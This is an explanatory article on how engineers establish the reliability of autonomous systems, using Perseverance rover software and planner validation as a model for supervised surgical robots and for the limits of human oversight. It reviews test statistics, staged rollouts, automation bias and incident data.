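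A single failure greatly increases the number of trials needed to show that a robot is reliable. *CORE-RL* (2026) calculates how many trials a simulated robot needs to show, with 90% confidence, that its failure rate is below 5%. The robot needs 45 trials if none fail, 77 if one fails, 105 if two fail and 132 if three fail.

A test that allows no failures is also hard to pass, even for a reliable robot. A robot that fails on average once in 1,000 attempts has only a 5% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. To have an 80% chance of passing, it would have to fail only about once in 13,000 attempts. A good robot is more likely to pass a longer test that allows a few failures, but in surgery each failure could injure a patient.

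### When a perfect record misleads

*Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) states the usual simplifying assumption that every run has the same probability of failure. That assumption is wrong if the robot will face harder cases in use than in the test.

For example, suppose a robot never fails on a healthy gallbladder but fails on 20% of inflamed ones. If 10% of a hospital's patients had inflamed gallbladders, the robot would fail in 2% of its operations there, 20 times the limit of 1 in 1,000. Running 3 million trials on healthy organs instead of 3,000 wouldn't reveal the problem, because the formula applies only to the kind of case tested.

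Trials may also fail together, as when Perseverance's visual odometry failures clustered heavily on one featureless stretch of ground. A thousand measurements on rocky ground would have been little help in predicting performance over the next 75 m. In surgery, 100 operations by one team on similar patients provide less evidence than 100 spread across different hospitals. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) therefore analyses records with consecutive failures separately from records with scattered failures.

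Other evidence can reduce the number of trials needed. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a paper on self-driving cars, argues that careful development and checks against rigorous requirements give some confidence that a part of the software has no faults. Simulated operation without failures adds to that confidence.

A simplified calculation shows how many trials this could save. Suppose engineers are 90% sure, before any trials, that the software has no dangerous fault, and assume that such a fault would make it fail once in 1,000 attempts. About 750 trials without a failure would make them 95% sure. If they started out only 50% sure, they would need about 2,900. The saving therefore depends on whether the engineers can justify that 90%, and even a long history of successful verification can't distinguish software that has no faults from software that fails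 very rarely.

### How Perseverance earned steeper slopes

When Perseverance landed, its path-planning software, ENav, could not take the rover up slopes that would tilt it more than 16 degrees. Maimone and colleagues explain that engineers based this limit on the worst performance of Scarecrow, a test rover for Curiosity, in pure sand dunes. The engineers chose the most difficult terrain they had measured because they didn't yet know how Perseverance would behave on Mars.

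The limit made little difference at first, since nearly all the driving on the crater floor could stay within it. But from sol 1096 to sol 1159 (20 March to 24 May 2024), the slopes were too steep or the rocks too dense for any AutoNav driving. People guided the rover about 1.5 km in those two months, over 35 drives. At AutoNav's usual average, that distance would have taken about 12 drives. AutoNav would probably have been slower than usual on such difficult ground, so the caution added at most about 23 drives.

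In April 2024 the team set up the AutoNav Roundtable to prepare the software for harder terrain. The group changed command sequences, limits such as the maximum tilt, and some of the software. Engineers can change a limit much faster than they can replace software. By that autumn, Perseverance was driving itself up slopes of more than 20 degrees.

Before changing the limits, the engineers ran Monte Carlo studies, which repeat a simulated drive many times under different conditions. *Machine Learning Based Path Planning for Improved Rover Navigation* describes a Monte Carlo simulator that JPL built for ENav. The rover starts at one side of a map and has to reach a goal 80 m away. The software simulates how the rover settles and slips and what its cameras would see. A trial ends when the rover reaches the goal, finds no path, breaks a safety limit or runs out of time. In *MLNav* (2022), researchers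 ran ENav on 1,500 simulated terrains with different slopes and rock densities.

If a rover broke no safety limit in 1,500 simulated drives, the formula would put the rate of violations below 0.2%, but only for the simulated terrains. Maimone and colleagues write that their studies proved the new limits wouldn't affect overall performance, but that claim is too strong if the real ground differs from the simulated ground. The rover stayed safe on the unexpectedly loose Summerland Trail because it also had slip limits and people could change the route when it stopped.

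The engineers used data from Mars to change the force limits on the rover's arm. The arm locks into restraints before each drive, and unlocking it sometimes produced enough sideways force to trigger fault protection, although nothing was wrong. In the first such stop, on sol 279, the force exceeded the limit by only one newton. The engineers raised the limit, but two more false alarms followed in 2024, probably because the rover was cold and steeply tilted.

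They then designed separate limits for the locked position, still within what the arm's structure could bear. They checked these limits with a model that uses the rover's tilt and the arm's temperature to predict the force. They had fitted the model to measurements from sols 17 to 1289. A false alarm is still possible in the worst conditions, but much less likely. These measurements are better evidence than a simulation alone because they come from the same arm doing the same movement on Mars.

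### New software, with the new features switched off

The Roundtable's software changes became part of version S8.1, which contained 14 changes to the rover's mobility software, 12 to ENav and two to global localization. All 14 were inside one component, which engineers can replace without changing the rest of the flight software. That makes testing faster because fewer other functions need retesting.

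Testing still took longer than planned. The team installed S8.1 on its test systems on 6 November 2024, but Perseverance's full-size twin was missing the motors that engineers had taken for endurance tests. It couldn't drive until 11 March 2025, when it returned with no motors in its middle wheels, which rolled freely. Managers postponed the final review from 5 May to 17 June, but the mobility team couldn't finish in time.

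The managers then allowed Perseverance to use S8.1 on two conditions. The team had to finish testing every mobility change that it couldn't switch off, and keep the other new features off until it had tested those too. The rover started using S8.1 on 8 August 2025. Some of the tests were still going on when Maimone and colleagues wrote their 2026 paper, partly because the team was short of staff.

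Maimone and colleagues call this arrangement unusual but reasonable. It let the mission keep to its schedule without relying on untested features, but it also put code on the rover before testing was complete. That was safe only if the switches worked and the team had correctly identified which changes it couldn't disable.

The Perseverance team has also been slow to patch the rover's software. Curiosity received 13 "hot patches", small fixes that don't need a full software release, in its first ten years on Mars, or about one every 9.2 months. Perseverance had received two by early 2026, or one every 30 months. Maimone and colleagues attribute part of the difference to greater caution among managers and the software team, because Perseverance has to be working when a future lander comes to collect its samples. The mission also had no formal procedure for hot patches yet, although two of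 the engineers on the paper had written Curiosity's.

The patch rate is only a rough measure of caution. A rover with fewer faults needs fewer patches, and S8.1 combined 14 changes that might otherwise have come separately. Patching less is also risky because a known fault can stay on the rover longer.

### How the On Board Planner earned its place

The On Board Planner was harder to test than a new tilt limit because it can rearrange a whole day in many ways. Reich and Chien (2025), in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Trusted Autonomy on Mars*, report that it makes 5 to 55 schedules per sol, and that each can lead to a different result. Engineers had tested earlier planning software for satellites mainly by running whole scenarios, but they judged that this wouldn't be enough for Perseverance because the rover is more complex and its surroundings change more.

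The engineers therefore tested the planner one capability at a time. Parjan and Gaines's *In OBP We Trust* describes a test in which the planner could run activity C only if activity A had succeeded and activity B had finished. The engineer deliberately made A fail, and the planner correctly dropped C. It still ran two later activities, because the engineers had told it to run them whether or not C took place. The real drive plans use the same structure, so that one cancelled activity doesn't stop everything after it.

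The tests ran on four systems, each closer to the real rover:

- a simple simulator that ran the real planner with everything else simulated;
- a software copy of the rover's whole flight system, which ran several times faster than real time and handled most of the formal tests;
- a laboratory system with real flight computers but no motors;
- the full-size twin.

According to Parjan and Gaines, the team checked the first release against 154 requirements in 32 groups of tests. The tests exposed 57 anomalies. Engineers corrected some of these in the software and worked around others, for example by adding a flight rule. A workaround like this makes the system safe to use but gives people one more thing to check.

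A later count by Reich and Chien, which seems to cover a slightly different set of tests, lists 59 problems found in testing and six anomalies in flight. The tests found about ten problems for each one that first appeared on Mars, though the number of faults that haven't appeared yet is unknown.

Most of the testing began after Perseverance had been working on Mars for more than a year, so engineers could rerun real plans from sols 100 to 600 with the planner in control. These included plans from the 2022 rapid drive towards Jezero's ancient delta, which Rankin, Del Sesto and colleagues describe in *Perseverance Rapid Traverse Campaign* (2023). Reich and Chien explain that the real plans and data replaced formal Monte Carlo tests, which would have been critical if the planner had started work at landing. Real plans can't cover every future sol, but they reduce the risk of testing the planner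 on unrepresentative days.

JPL then introduced the planner in stages, a method that Waldram (2025), in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout*, calls "crawl, walk, run":

1. **July and November 2022:** The full-size twin carried out plans under the planner's control, including an AutoNav drive.
2. **May to July 2023:** The planner controlled Perseverance itself three times. The first trial lasted about 30 minutes and used dummy activities that moved nothing. The next added radio contact, sleep and heating, again with dummy activities. In the third, the planner ran a whole sol of real work.
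3. **August 2023:** The operations team rehearsed with the twin for almost two weeks, using realistic shifts and procedures.
4. **5 October 2023:** The planner took over daily operations. It could start activities early or late but had to keep them in order.
5. **Second release:** The planner could also change the order within limits that people set, and add optional activities.

Staff also needed training. More than 150 people took part in the programme, which had seven sessions and over ten hours of material. For about six months after the planner entered service, the mission added supervision by giving each shift a specialist who understood the planner's behaviour and checked its results. Other engineers took over these duties once they had more experience.

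Some of the planner's functions have never been switched on, and Waldram says they won't be during this mission. They include extending activities to fill spare time, using preferred start times and making the best use of the data limit. The team decided that the benefits didn't justify further development and testing. When Parjan and Gaines wrote their paper, they still expected expanding activities to be in the second release.

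By 29 January 2025, the planner had carried out 257 plans over 429 sols, and no anomaly had forced the team back to fixed schedules. Waldram counts 25 incident reports connected with the new system, including changes to tools and procedures on Earth. Six involved a failed activity.

By the earlier formula, 257 plans without a forced return show only that the rate of forced returns is below about 1.2% per plan. At the team's pace of roughly 195 plans a year, that still allows about two forced returns a year, so the flight record alone was never enough to show that the planner was extremely reliable. The mission could accept this because separate fault protection guards the rover and the team could go back to the old method within a planning cycle.

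### A similar path for surgery

A surgical team can't put a cut artery back as it was, so a robot that operates on soft tissue would need stronger evidence at each stage. Surgeons already have a general scheme for introducing new operations, the IDEAL framework, which runs from the first few patients to comparative trials and long-term monitoring. For a robot like SRT-H, a path modelled on the rover's might look like this:

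| Stage | What it could show | What it would leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Which combinations of anatomy, bleeding and camera faults cause mistakes | Anything the simulator represents badly |
| Ex vivo tissue | Whether the robot can grip, clip and cut real organs, including diseased ones | Breathing and blood under pressure |
| Living animals | Whether it copes with movement and bleeding, and whether the tissue heals | Human anatomy and human disease |
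| Recordings of human operations | Whether it identifies structures correctly in real patients | The effects of its own movements |
| One supervised step in patients | Whether it performs that step safely with a surgeon ready to take over | Very rare complications |

The recordings would serve the same purpose as the old rover plans. The software could analyse a video and choose its next action without controlling anything, and surgeons could compare its choice with what the surgeon in the video did. The comparison would end as soon as they differed, because the video can't show how the tissue would have responded to the robot.

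In the early stages, researchers should look for difficult cases instead of waiting for them to turn up. An inflamed gallbladder or an artery in an unusual place is more informative than another healthy organ. But researchers would then have to report results for each kind of case separately, since the robot could look better or worse than it would be in an ordinary hospital, depending on how many of the test cases were difficult.

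The first step in patients should be low-risk, such as moving the camera or holding tissue aside. As with S8.1, the robot could carry software for later steps with those functions switched off. A surgeon might approve every movement at first, then approve a short series at a time, and eventually only watch. The hospital should decide beforehand which results would allow each change and which would reverse it.

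A hospital that removes 300 gallbladders a year would need ten years to reach 3,000 operations, while 30 such hospitals together would need four months. Even a proven serious-injury rate of 1 in 1,000 might not be low enough. At that rate, robots doing all of the roughly 750,000 gallbladder removals in the United States each year would seriously injure about 750 people.

### What to measure

A count of successful operations would miss many of the robot's mistakes, because a supervising surgeon would prevent them from causing harm. Three other measurements would be more useful.

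The **intervention rate** is the share of steps in which a person has to correct the robot or take over. STAR needed a manual adjustment for 34% of its stitches in living pigs, which is too high to leave it unsupervised. But the rate can also fall because the patients are easier to operate on or because the surgeon has stopped noticing errors. Independent reviewers should therefore watch the recordings, judge what would have happened without each intervention, and look for mistakes that nobody corrected.

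A dropped clip that delays surgery by a minute should count less than a clip on the wrong duct. Rover operators already separate faults that waste time from risks to the hardware, and surgical tests could set a different limit for each kind of error. Researchers need only 29 trials without a minor delay to show that such delays happen in fewer than one operation in ten, but they need about 3,000 without a duct injury to show that those injuries happen in fewer than one in 1,000. Near misses are useful because they are more common than injuries. If a robot repeatedly moves towards the wrong duct and the surgeon stops it each time, researchers can tell that it isn't ready without waiting for an injury.

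A robot that recognises its limits and asks for help can be safer than a more skilful one that doesn't. To measure this, researchers need to know what share of the cases that needed a person led to a request, and what share of the requests were necessary. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have anatomy that the robot can't handle, and it asks for help with 45 of them and with 95 patients it could have handled alone. It has caught 90% of the difficult cases, but only 32% of its 140 requests were necessary. The five patients it missed are the main danger, while the unnecessary requests take up the surgeon's time. Researchers need both measures because a robot that always asked for help would catch every difficult case but save no work.

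The timing of each request also matters, because a handover after an artery has started to bleed is much less useful than one a minute earlier. Difficult cases are also scarce. To show that the robot misses fewer than 10% of them, researchers would need 29 in a row without a miss. If 5% of cases are difficult, that would take about 580 operations.

These results apply only to the version of the software that produced them. JPL could limit its repeat tests after S8.1 because the changes were confined to one component. With a retrained neural network, engineers can't be as sure which earlier results still hold. At a minimum, they would have to repeat the difficult cases with the new version, then return to closer supervision in patients until it had built up its own record.

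## How well does human supervision work, and what does it cost?

A surgeon who controls every movement of a robot usually copes when part of it fails. People who only watch a machine are less reliable, because their attention drifts, their skills fade and they tend to trust a system that has usually been right. Most of the evidence for this comes from factories, aviation, driving and medical imaging. Evidence on surgeons taking over from autonomous robots is scarce, partly because hospitals use few such robots.

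### Why better automation needs a better supervisor

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator. Once the machine does the easy, frequent work, the operator is left with the rare, difficult work and gets less practice at it.

Her main examples were industrial plants. An experienced operator changes a setting with a few well-judged adjustments and the process settles quickly, while a novice overcorrects and makes the process swing back and forth around the target. After a long time watching an automatic system, the experienced operator may perform like a novice. By the time a person has to take over, something has probably already gone wrong, so the job needs more skill than usual.

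Suppose a surgeon supervises 200 robotic operations a year. If the robot hands over control once in 20 operations, the surgeon takes over ten times a year. If engineers improve it until it hands over once in 1,000, the surgeon takes over once every five years, probably during an unusually difficult case. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most investment in operator training.

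Bainbridge cites studies showing that even highly motivated people can't keep watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. An alarm helps, but then someone has to notice if the alarm fails.

A person taking over also needs to know what the machine has been doing. In manually controlled plants, operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Researchers now call this knowledge situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what will happen next. Someone who has stopped following the machine's work can lose all three abilities.

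According to Bainbridge, an operator can handle a failure if the process can safely run for several minutes while they investigate, but the response has to be automatic if the process fails within seconds and without warning. Perseverance's fault protection responds automatically. With STAR, the stitching robot, a person can help only before the needle fires.

Her paper argues mostly from industrial experience and doesn't measure how often supervisors fail. Her argument also doesn't imply that automation makes things worse overall. *The digital scalpel* warns surgeons about the complacency that autopilots produced in aviation, but also credits autopilots with a dramatic improvement in flight safety.

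Some evidence of skill loss comes from medicine. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* on four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, during colonoscopy. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study wasn't a randomised trial, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the drop. These doctors still handled the instrument themselves, whereas a surgeon who only watched a robot would also lose practice at the movements.

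*The ironies of human factors* (2025) objects to treating people mainly as a source of error. It argues that procedures and automation would rarely work if people couldn't vary what they do. Perseverance's planners, for example, tried several ways of driving to get the rover up the slope on Summerland Trail.

### When people accept a wrong answer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow bad advice, from errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the machine gave no warning.

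The clearest measurement of how well human supervision works comes from radiology. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
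|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the best group got fewer than half of the misleading cases right. The exact figures don't apply to hospitals, because users would probably stop trusting a real product that was wrong 30% of the time.

Surgeons can also be too generous when judging AI answers. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* describes a study by Leon and colleagues in which surgeons rated language models' answers to 15 complex heart surgery cases. After seeing expert answers, the surgeons changed 7.57% of their ratings from favourable to unfavourable and only 2.59% the other way. Neither experiment involved a robot, but a surgeon approving a robot's plan does a similar task, often with less time.

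Rover planners could face the same problem if AI-planned routes became routine. The method was new to them in December 2025, so they had good reason to check the routes closely. After a hundred good routes, a reviewer might check the next one less carefully.

Reviewers could sketch their own route before seeing the model's, but that would use up much of the time the model saved. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study in which computer assistance made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and had the added work of checking the computer.

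### Taking over in a few seconds

Levendovics, Drexler and colleagues (2025) used surgical equipment to test handover in a driving task in *Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness During Autonomous Vehicle Handover*. Fifteen licensed drivers operated a da Vinci console fitted with a steering wheel and pedals and connected to a driving simulator. While the car drove itself for 40 to 60 seconds, they kept their heads out of the display and typed a message on a phone.

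An alarm then gave the drivers control three seconds before the car reached a pedestrian. In two of the four scenarios the pedestrian stepped into the road, and in the other two the alarm was false. They took an average of 2.8 seconds to start steering or braking in runs that ended in a collision and 2.7 seconds in runs that didn't. When the danger was real, a driver with an average reaction had about a quarter of a second left.

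Reaction time didn't distinguish good handovers from bad ones, but situation awareness may have. In the last two scenarios, drivers who answered more questions about the scene correctly had fewer collisions, but across all four scenarios the link was too weak to rule out chance. Testing each scenario separately also makes a chance finding more likely, and neither of the two positive results would remain statistically significant after a standard correction for this. Some questions, such as one about the colour of the pedestrian's trousers, had little to do with avoiding a crash.

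A surgeon watching a robot should start with a better picture of the situation than a driver typing on a phone, but stopping a bleeding artery is harder than braking. Designers also can't plan around an average reaction time. Levendovics and colleagues cite research in which drivers took from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds to take over when there was no immediate danger.

People and machines seem to work together better when the person keeps doing part of the task. In a simulated task covered by *Human-Robot collaboration in surgery* (2025), a review, teams of people and AI succeeded every time. They had fewer collisions when the people controlled the grippers and the AI controlled the cautery tool, which uses heat to cut or seal tissue. In other studies in the review, automated camera control reduced the surgeon's workload. A surgeon who shares the work keeps practising and doesn't have to work out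 what is happening after an alarm.

### What goes wrong when the surgeon has full control

Records of da Vinci operations show how often robots fail while a surgeon controls every movement. Many of these records come from MAUDE, the FDA's public database of incidents involving medical devices. *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues, 2016) analyses its reports from 2000 to 2013, and *Adverse events and device malfunctions in da Vinci robotic surgery* (Hsieh and Huang, 2025) covers those from January 2015 to June 2025. *Reliability of the da Vinci robotic surgical system* (Paciotti, Fasulo and Lughezzani, 2025) combines 25 published studies covering 3.3 million operations.

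The table gives rates per 100,000 operations:

| | Alemzadeh and colleagues | Hsieh and Huang | Paciotti and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reports, or malfunctions | 609 reports | 420 reports | About 1,000 malfunctions |
| Conversions to another method | 45 | 22 | About 90, because of malfunctions |
| Injuries | 80 | 55 | About 10, because of malfunctions |
| Deaths | 8 | 3 | Not given |

The figures from Paciotti and colleagues work out to roughly one injury for every 100 malfunctions. Many malfunctions are minor, and Alemzadeh and colleagues found that about 11% of reported malfunctions were detected before the operation began. Even so, the low injury rate suggests that an active surgeon and a bedside team can deal with most failures before they hurt the patient. It is weaker evidence that a surgeon who has been watching an autonomous robot, and may be out of practice, could do the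 same.

Alemzadeh and colleagues found 1,078 reports of da Vinci robots operating in ways the surgeon didn't intend, which included 52 injuries and two deaths. Some instruments moved without a command, while others failed to respond or switched themselves on or off. So even in teleoperation, the surgeon has to watch the machine for faults while operating it.

**How much the reports miss**
Companies submitted about 98% of the reports that Alemzadeh and colleagues analysed. The reported malfunction rate was 0.46%, while hospitals that published their own figures averaged 3%. *Exploring robotic total hysterectomies*, a more recent study of another robot, the Senhance, found a similarly high rate, with surgeons recording malfunctions in 3.4% of 295 operations. Reports of broken da Vinci instruments also rose suddenly in mid-2012, around the time the manufacturer changed its reporting practices.

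Reported injuries and deaths have since fallen by about a third, from 88 to 58 per 100,000 operations, but it is uncertain whether surgery became safer. Alemzadeh and colleagues based the earlier rate on operations in the United States, while Hsieh and Huang based the later one on 15.9 million operations, which looks like a worldwide total. For comparison, UroToday's *Robotic Surgery and Patient Safety* (2025) gives 1.8 million operations worldwide in 2022 for just two da Vinci models. If hospitals abroad report fewer incidents to the US database, the rate could have fallen without any change in safety.

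Hsieh and Huang also found that reported injuries were about 30 times as frequent with the single-port da Vinci SP as with the X and Xi models. Surgeons may use the SP for different operations and report its problems more readily, so further investigation is needed to determine whether the design is responsible.

**Device faults and surgeon errors**
Alemzadeh and colleagues reviewed 410 injury reports from 2000 to 2012. Device malfunctions were involved in 62% and mistakes by surgeons or staff in 7%, while no cause was given in 19%. But they also cite a review of 50 gynaecological injuries and deaths from the same database that attributed 21% to operator error and 14% to technical failure.

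*Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery* (Keenan, Kavanagh and colleagues, 2026) discusses 61 malpractice cases in the United States and concludes that most claims concerned human error. But court records lean towards that explanation because patients' lawyers often look for a careless surgeon, while company reports lean towards device faults because companies have to report problems with their devices. Neither source gives a reliable ratio of device faults to human errors.

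Equipment faults and human decisions can also combine to cause harm. In one heart or chest operation that Alemzadeh and colleagues describe, a failed electronic part caused an error the robot couldn't recover from. The team had too little training for this, and the surgeon chose to work the camera by hand instead of switching to surgery without the robot. The operation took much longer than it should have, the gas holding the surgical space open escaped, and the patient was injured. A different decision might have limited the harm, but the surgeon only had to make one because the part failed.

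### Hours to review or seconds to act

Rover planners avoid some of the problems Bainbridge described, because they have hours to check a plan and don't have to watch a screen for a rare event. But they can't correct a bad assumption during the drive.

Rover operators also keep up their manual skills by setting the exact path for some drives themselves. A team that had left all the driving to AutoNav for years would have been badly prepared in 2024, when AutoNav couldn't handle the terrain for two months. Bainbridge similarly recommended that industrial operators take manual control for a short period in each shift.

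A surgeon can correct a mistake during the operation but may have only seconds to notice it. Keenan and colleagues warn that sitting at a console, away from the patient, can make a surgeon slower to recognize bleeding and make it harder to coordinate an emergency response with the bedside team.

Surgical teams can make some of these decisions beforehand, as rover teams do. *When seconds matter* recommends agreeing in advance how to troubleshoot a failed robot and when to convert, then practising with simulated emergencies. A surgeon who has already decided to convert if a fault persists for, say, two minutes doesn't have to make that choice while the patient bleeds.

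### Paying for supervision

Mars rovers lose time because people supervise them. After wildfires closed JPL on 8 January 2025, the Perseverance mission suspended operations for twelve days. The rover could wait safely, but it couldn't choose new work for itself. Recovering from faults also takes sols (Martian days). Maimone and colleagues don't report the total time the rover spends waiting, so readers can't calculate from their paper how much more science a less supervised rover would do.

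In surgery, the main cost is the surgeon's time. A robot that needs a surgeon's attention throughout saves none of it, even if it does all the cutting, and the surgeon may still get the blame for its mistakes. To save time, one surgeon would have to supervise several robots, and two patients might then need help at once. Suppose a surgeon watches three robots, each of which needs help 10% of the time at random. The chance that at least two need help at the same moment is:

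1 − 0.9³ − 3 × 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.028

Over three hours, that comes to about five minutes in which at least one patient has to wait. This is acceptable if the robot needs its camera cleaned, but not if it has cut an artery.

Training also takes a long time. Keenan and colleagues report estimates that a surgeon needs 150 to 250 robotic prostate removals to become proficient, which takes 1.5 to 2.5 years at 100 a year. If an autonomous robot did half of those operations, the surgeon would need three to five years, so a hospital might have to reserve operations for human surgeons or pay for more simulation.

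Simulation may not fully replace that practice. The *European Society of Coloproctology guideline on training in robotic colorectal surgery* (2024) found only one study, a conference abstract, of whether simulation drills improve results for patients. Eight surgeons in it trained on a simulator, and about 4% of their first 208 operations needed conversion. Rates of conversion and complications were above 8% in other departments at the hospital, which had started without simulation. But those departments did different operations, so the comparison is weak evidence of the training's effect.

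### Do staff losses favour autonomy?

Maimone and colleagues report that 53.2% of Perseverance's Robotic Operations team, or 25 people, left between September 2024 and December 2025. The mission replaced only 40% of them because of budget cuts. These figures imply that the team shrank by about a third, from about 47 people to 32.

| Reason for leaving | People |
|---|---|
| Job at another company | 7 |
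| JPL layoffs | 5 |
| Another role at JPL | 4 |
| Change in JPL's policy on remote work | 4 |
| Budget cuts | 4 |
| Return to university | 1 |

The departures included the head of the mechanisms group and the deputy leads for the arm, sampling and mechanisms. By the time of the paper, the team had filled every vacant leadership post except deputy lead for mechanisms. But a replacement doesn't immediately have the experience of the person who left, which matters because the mission's engineers have to diagnose faults they have never seen before.

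A smaller team has reason to want more autonomy, because a rover that can find its own position and rearrange its own day leaves people fewer details to work out on each shift. Perseverance set its one-sol distance record while people were leaving the team, a period that Maimone and colleagues describe as very productive. The autonomy that the team had already built and tested probably helped it keep going with fewer people.

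But engineers also have to develop that autonomy, test it and find out where it fails. A short-staffed team is most likely to postpone this work, because the rover still needs new plans in the meantime. When normal operations resumed after the fires, 17.6% of the team were still displaced from their homes. Their colleagues took on extra planning shifts, which significantly slowed the team's longer-term work.

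Staff losses therefore give the team more reason to use autonomy it has already tested, but they also make it harder to introduce new autonomy. For example, some of the new driving features in the rover's S8.1 software can't save any work until the team finishes testing them and switches them on.
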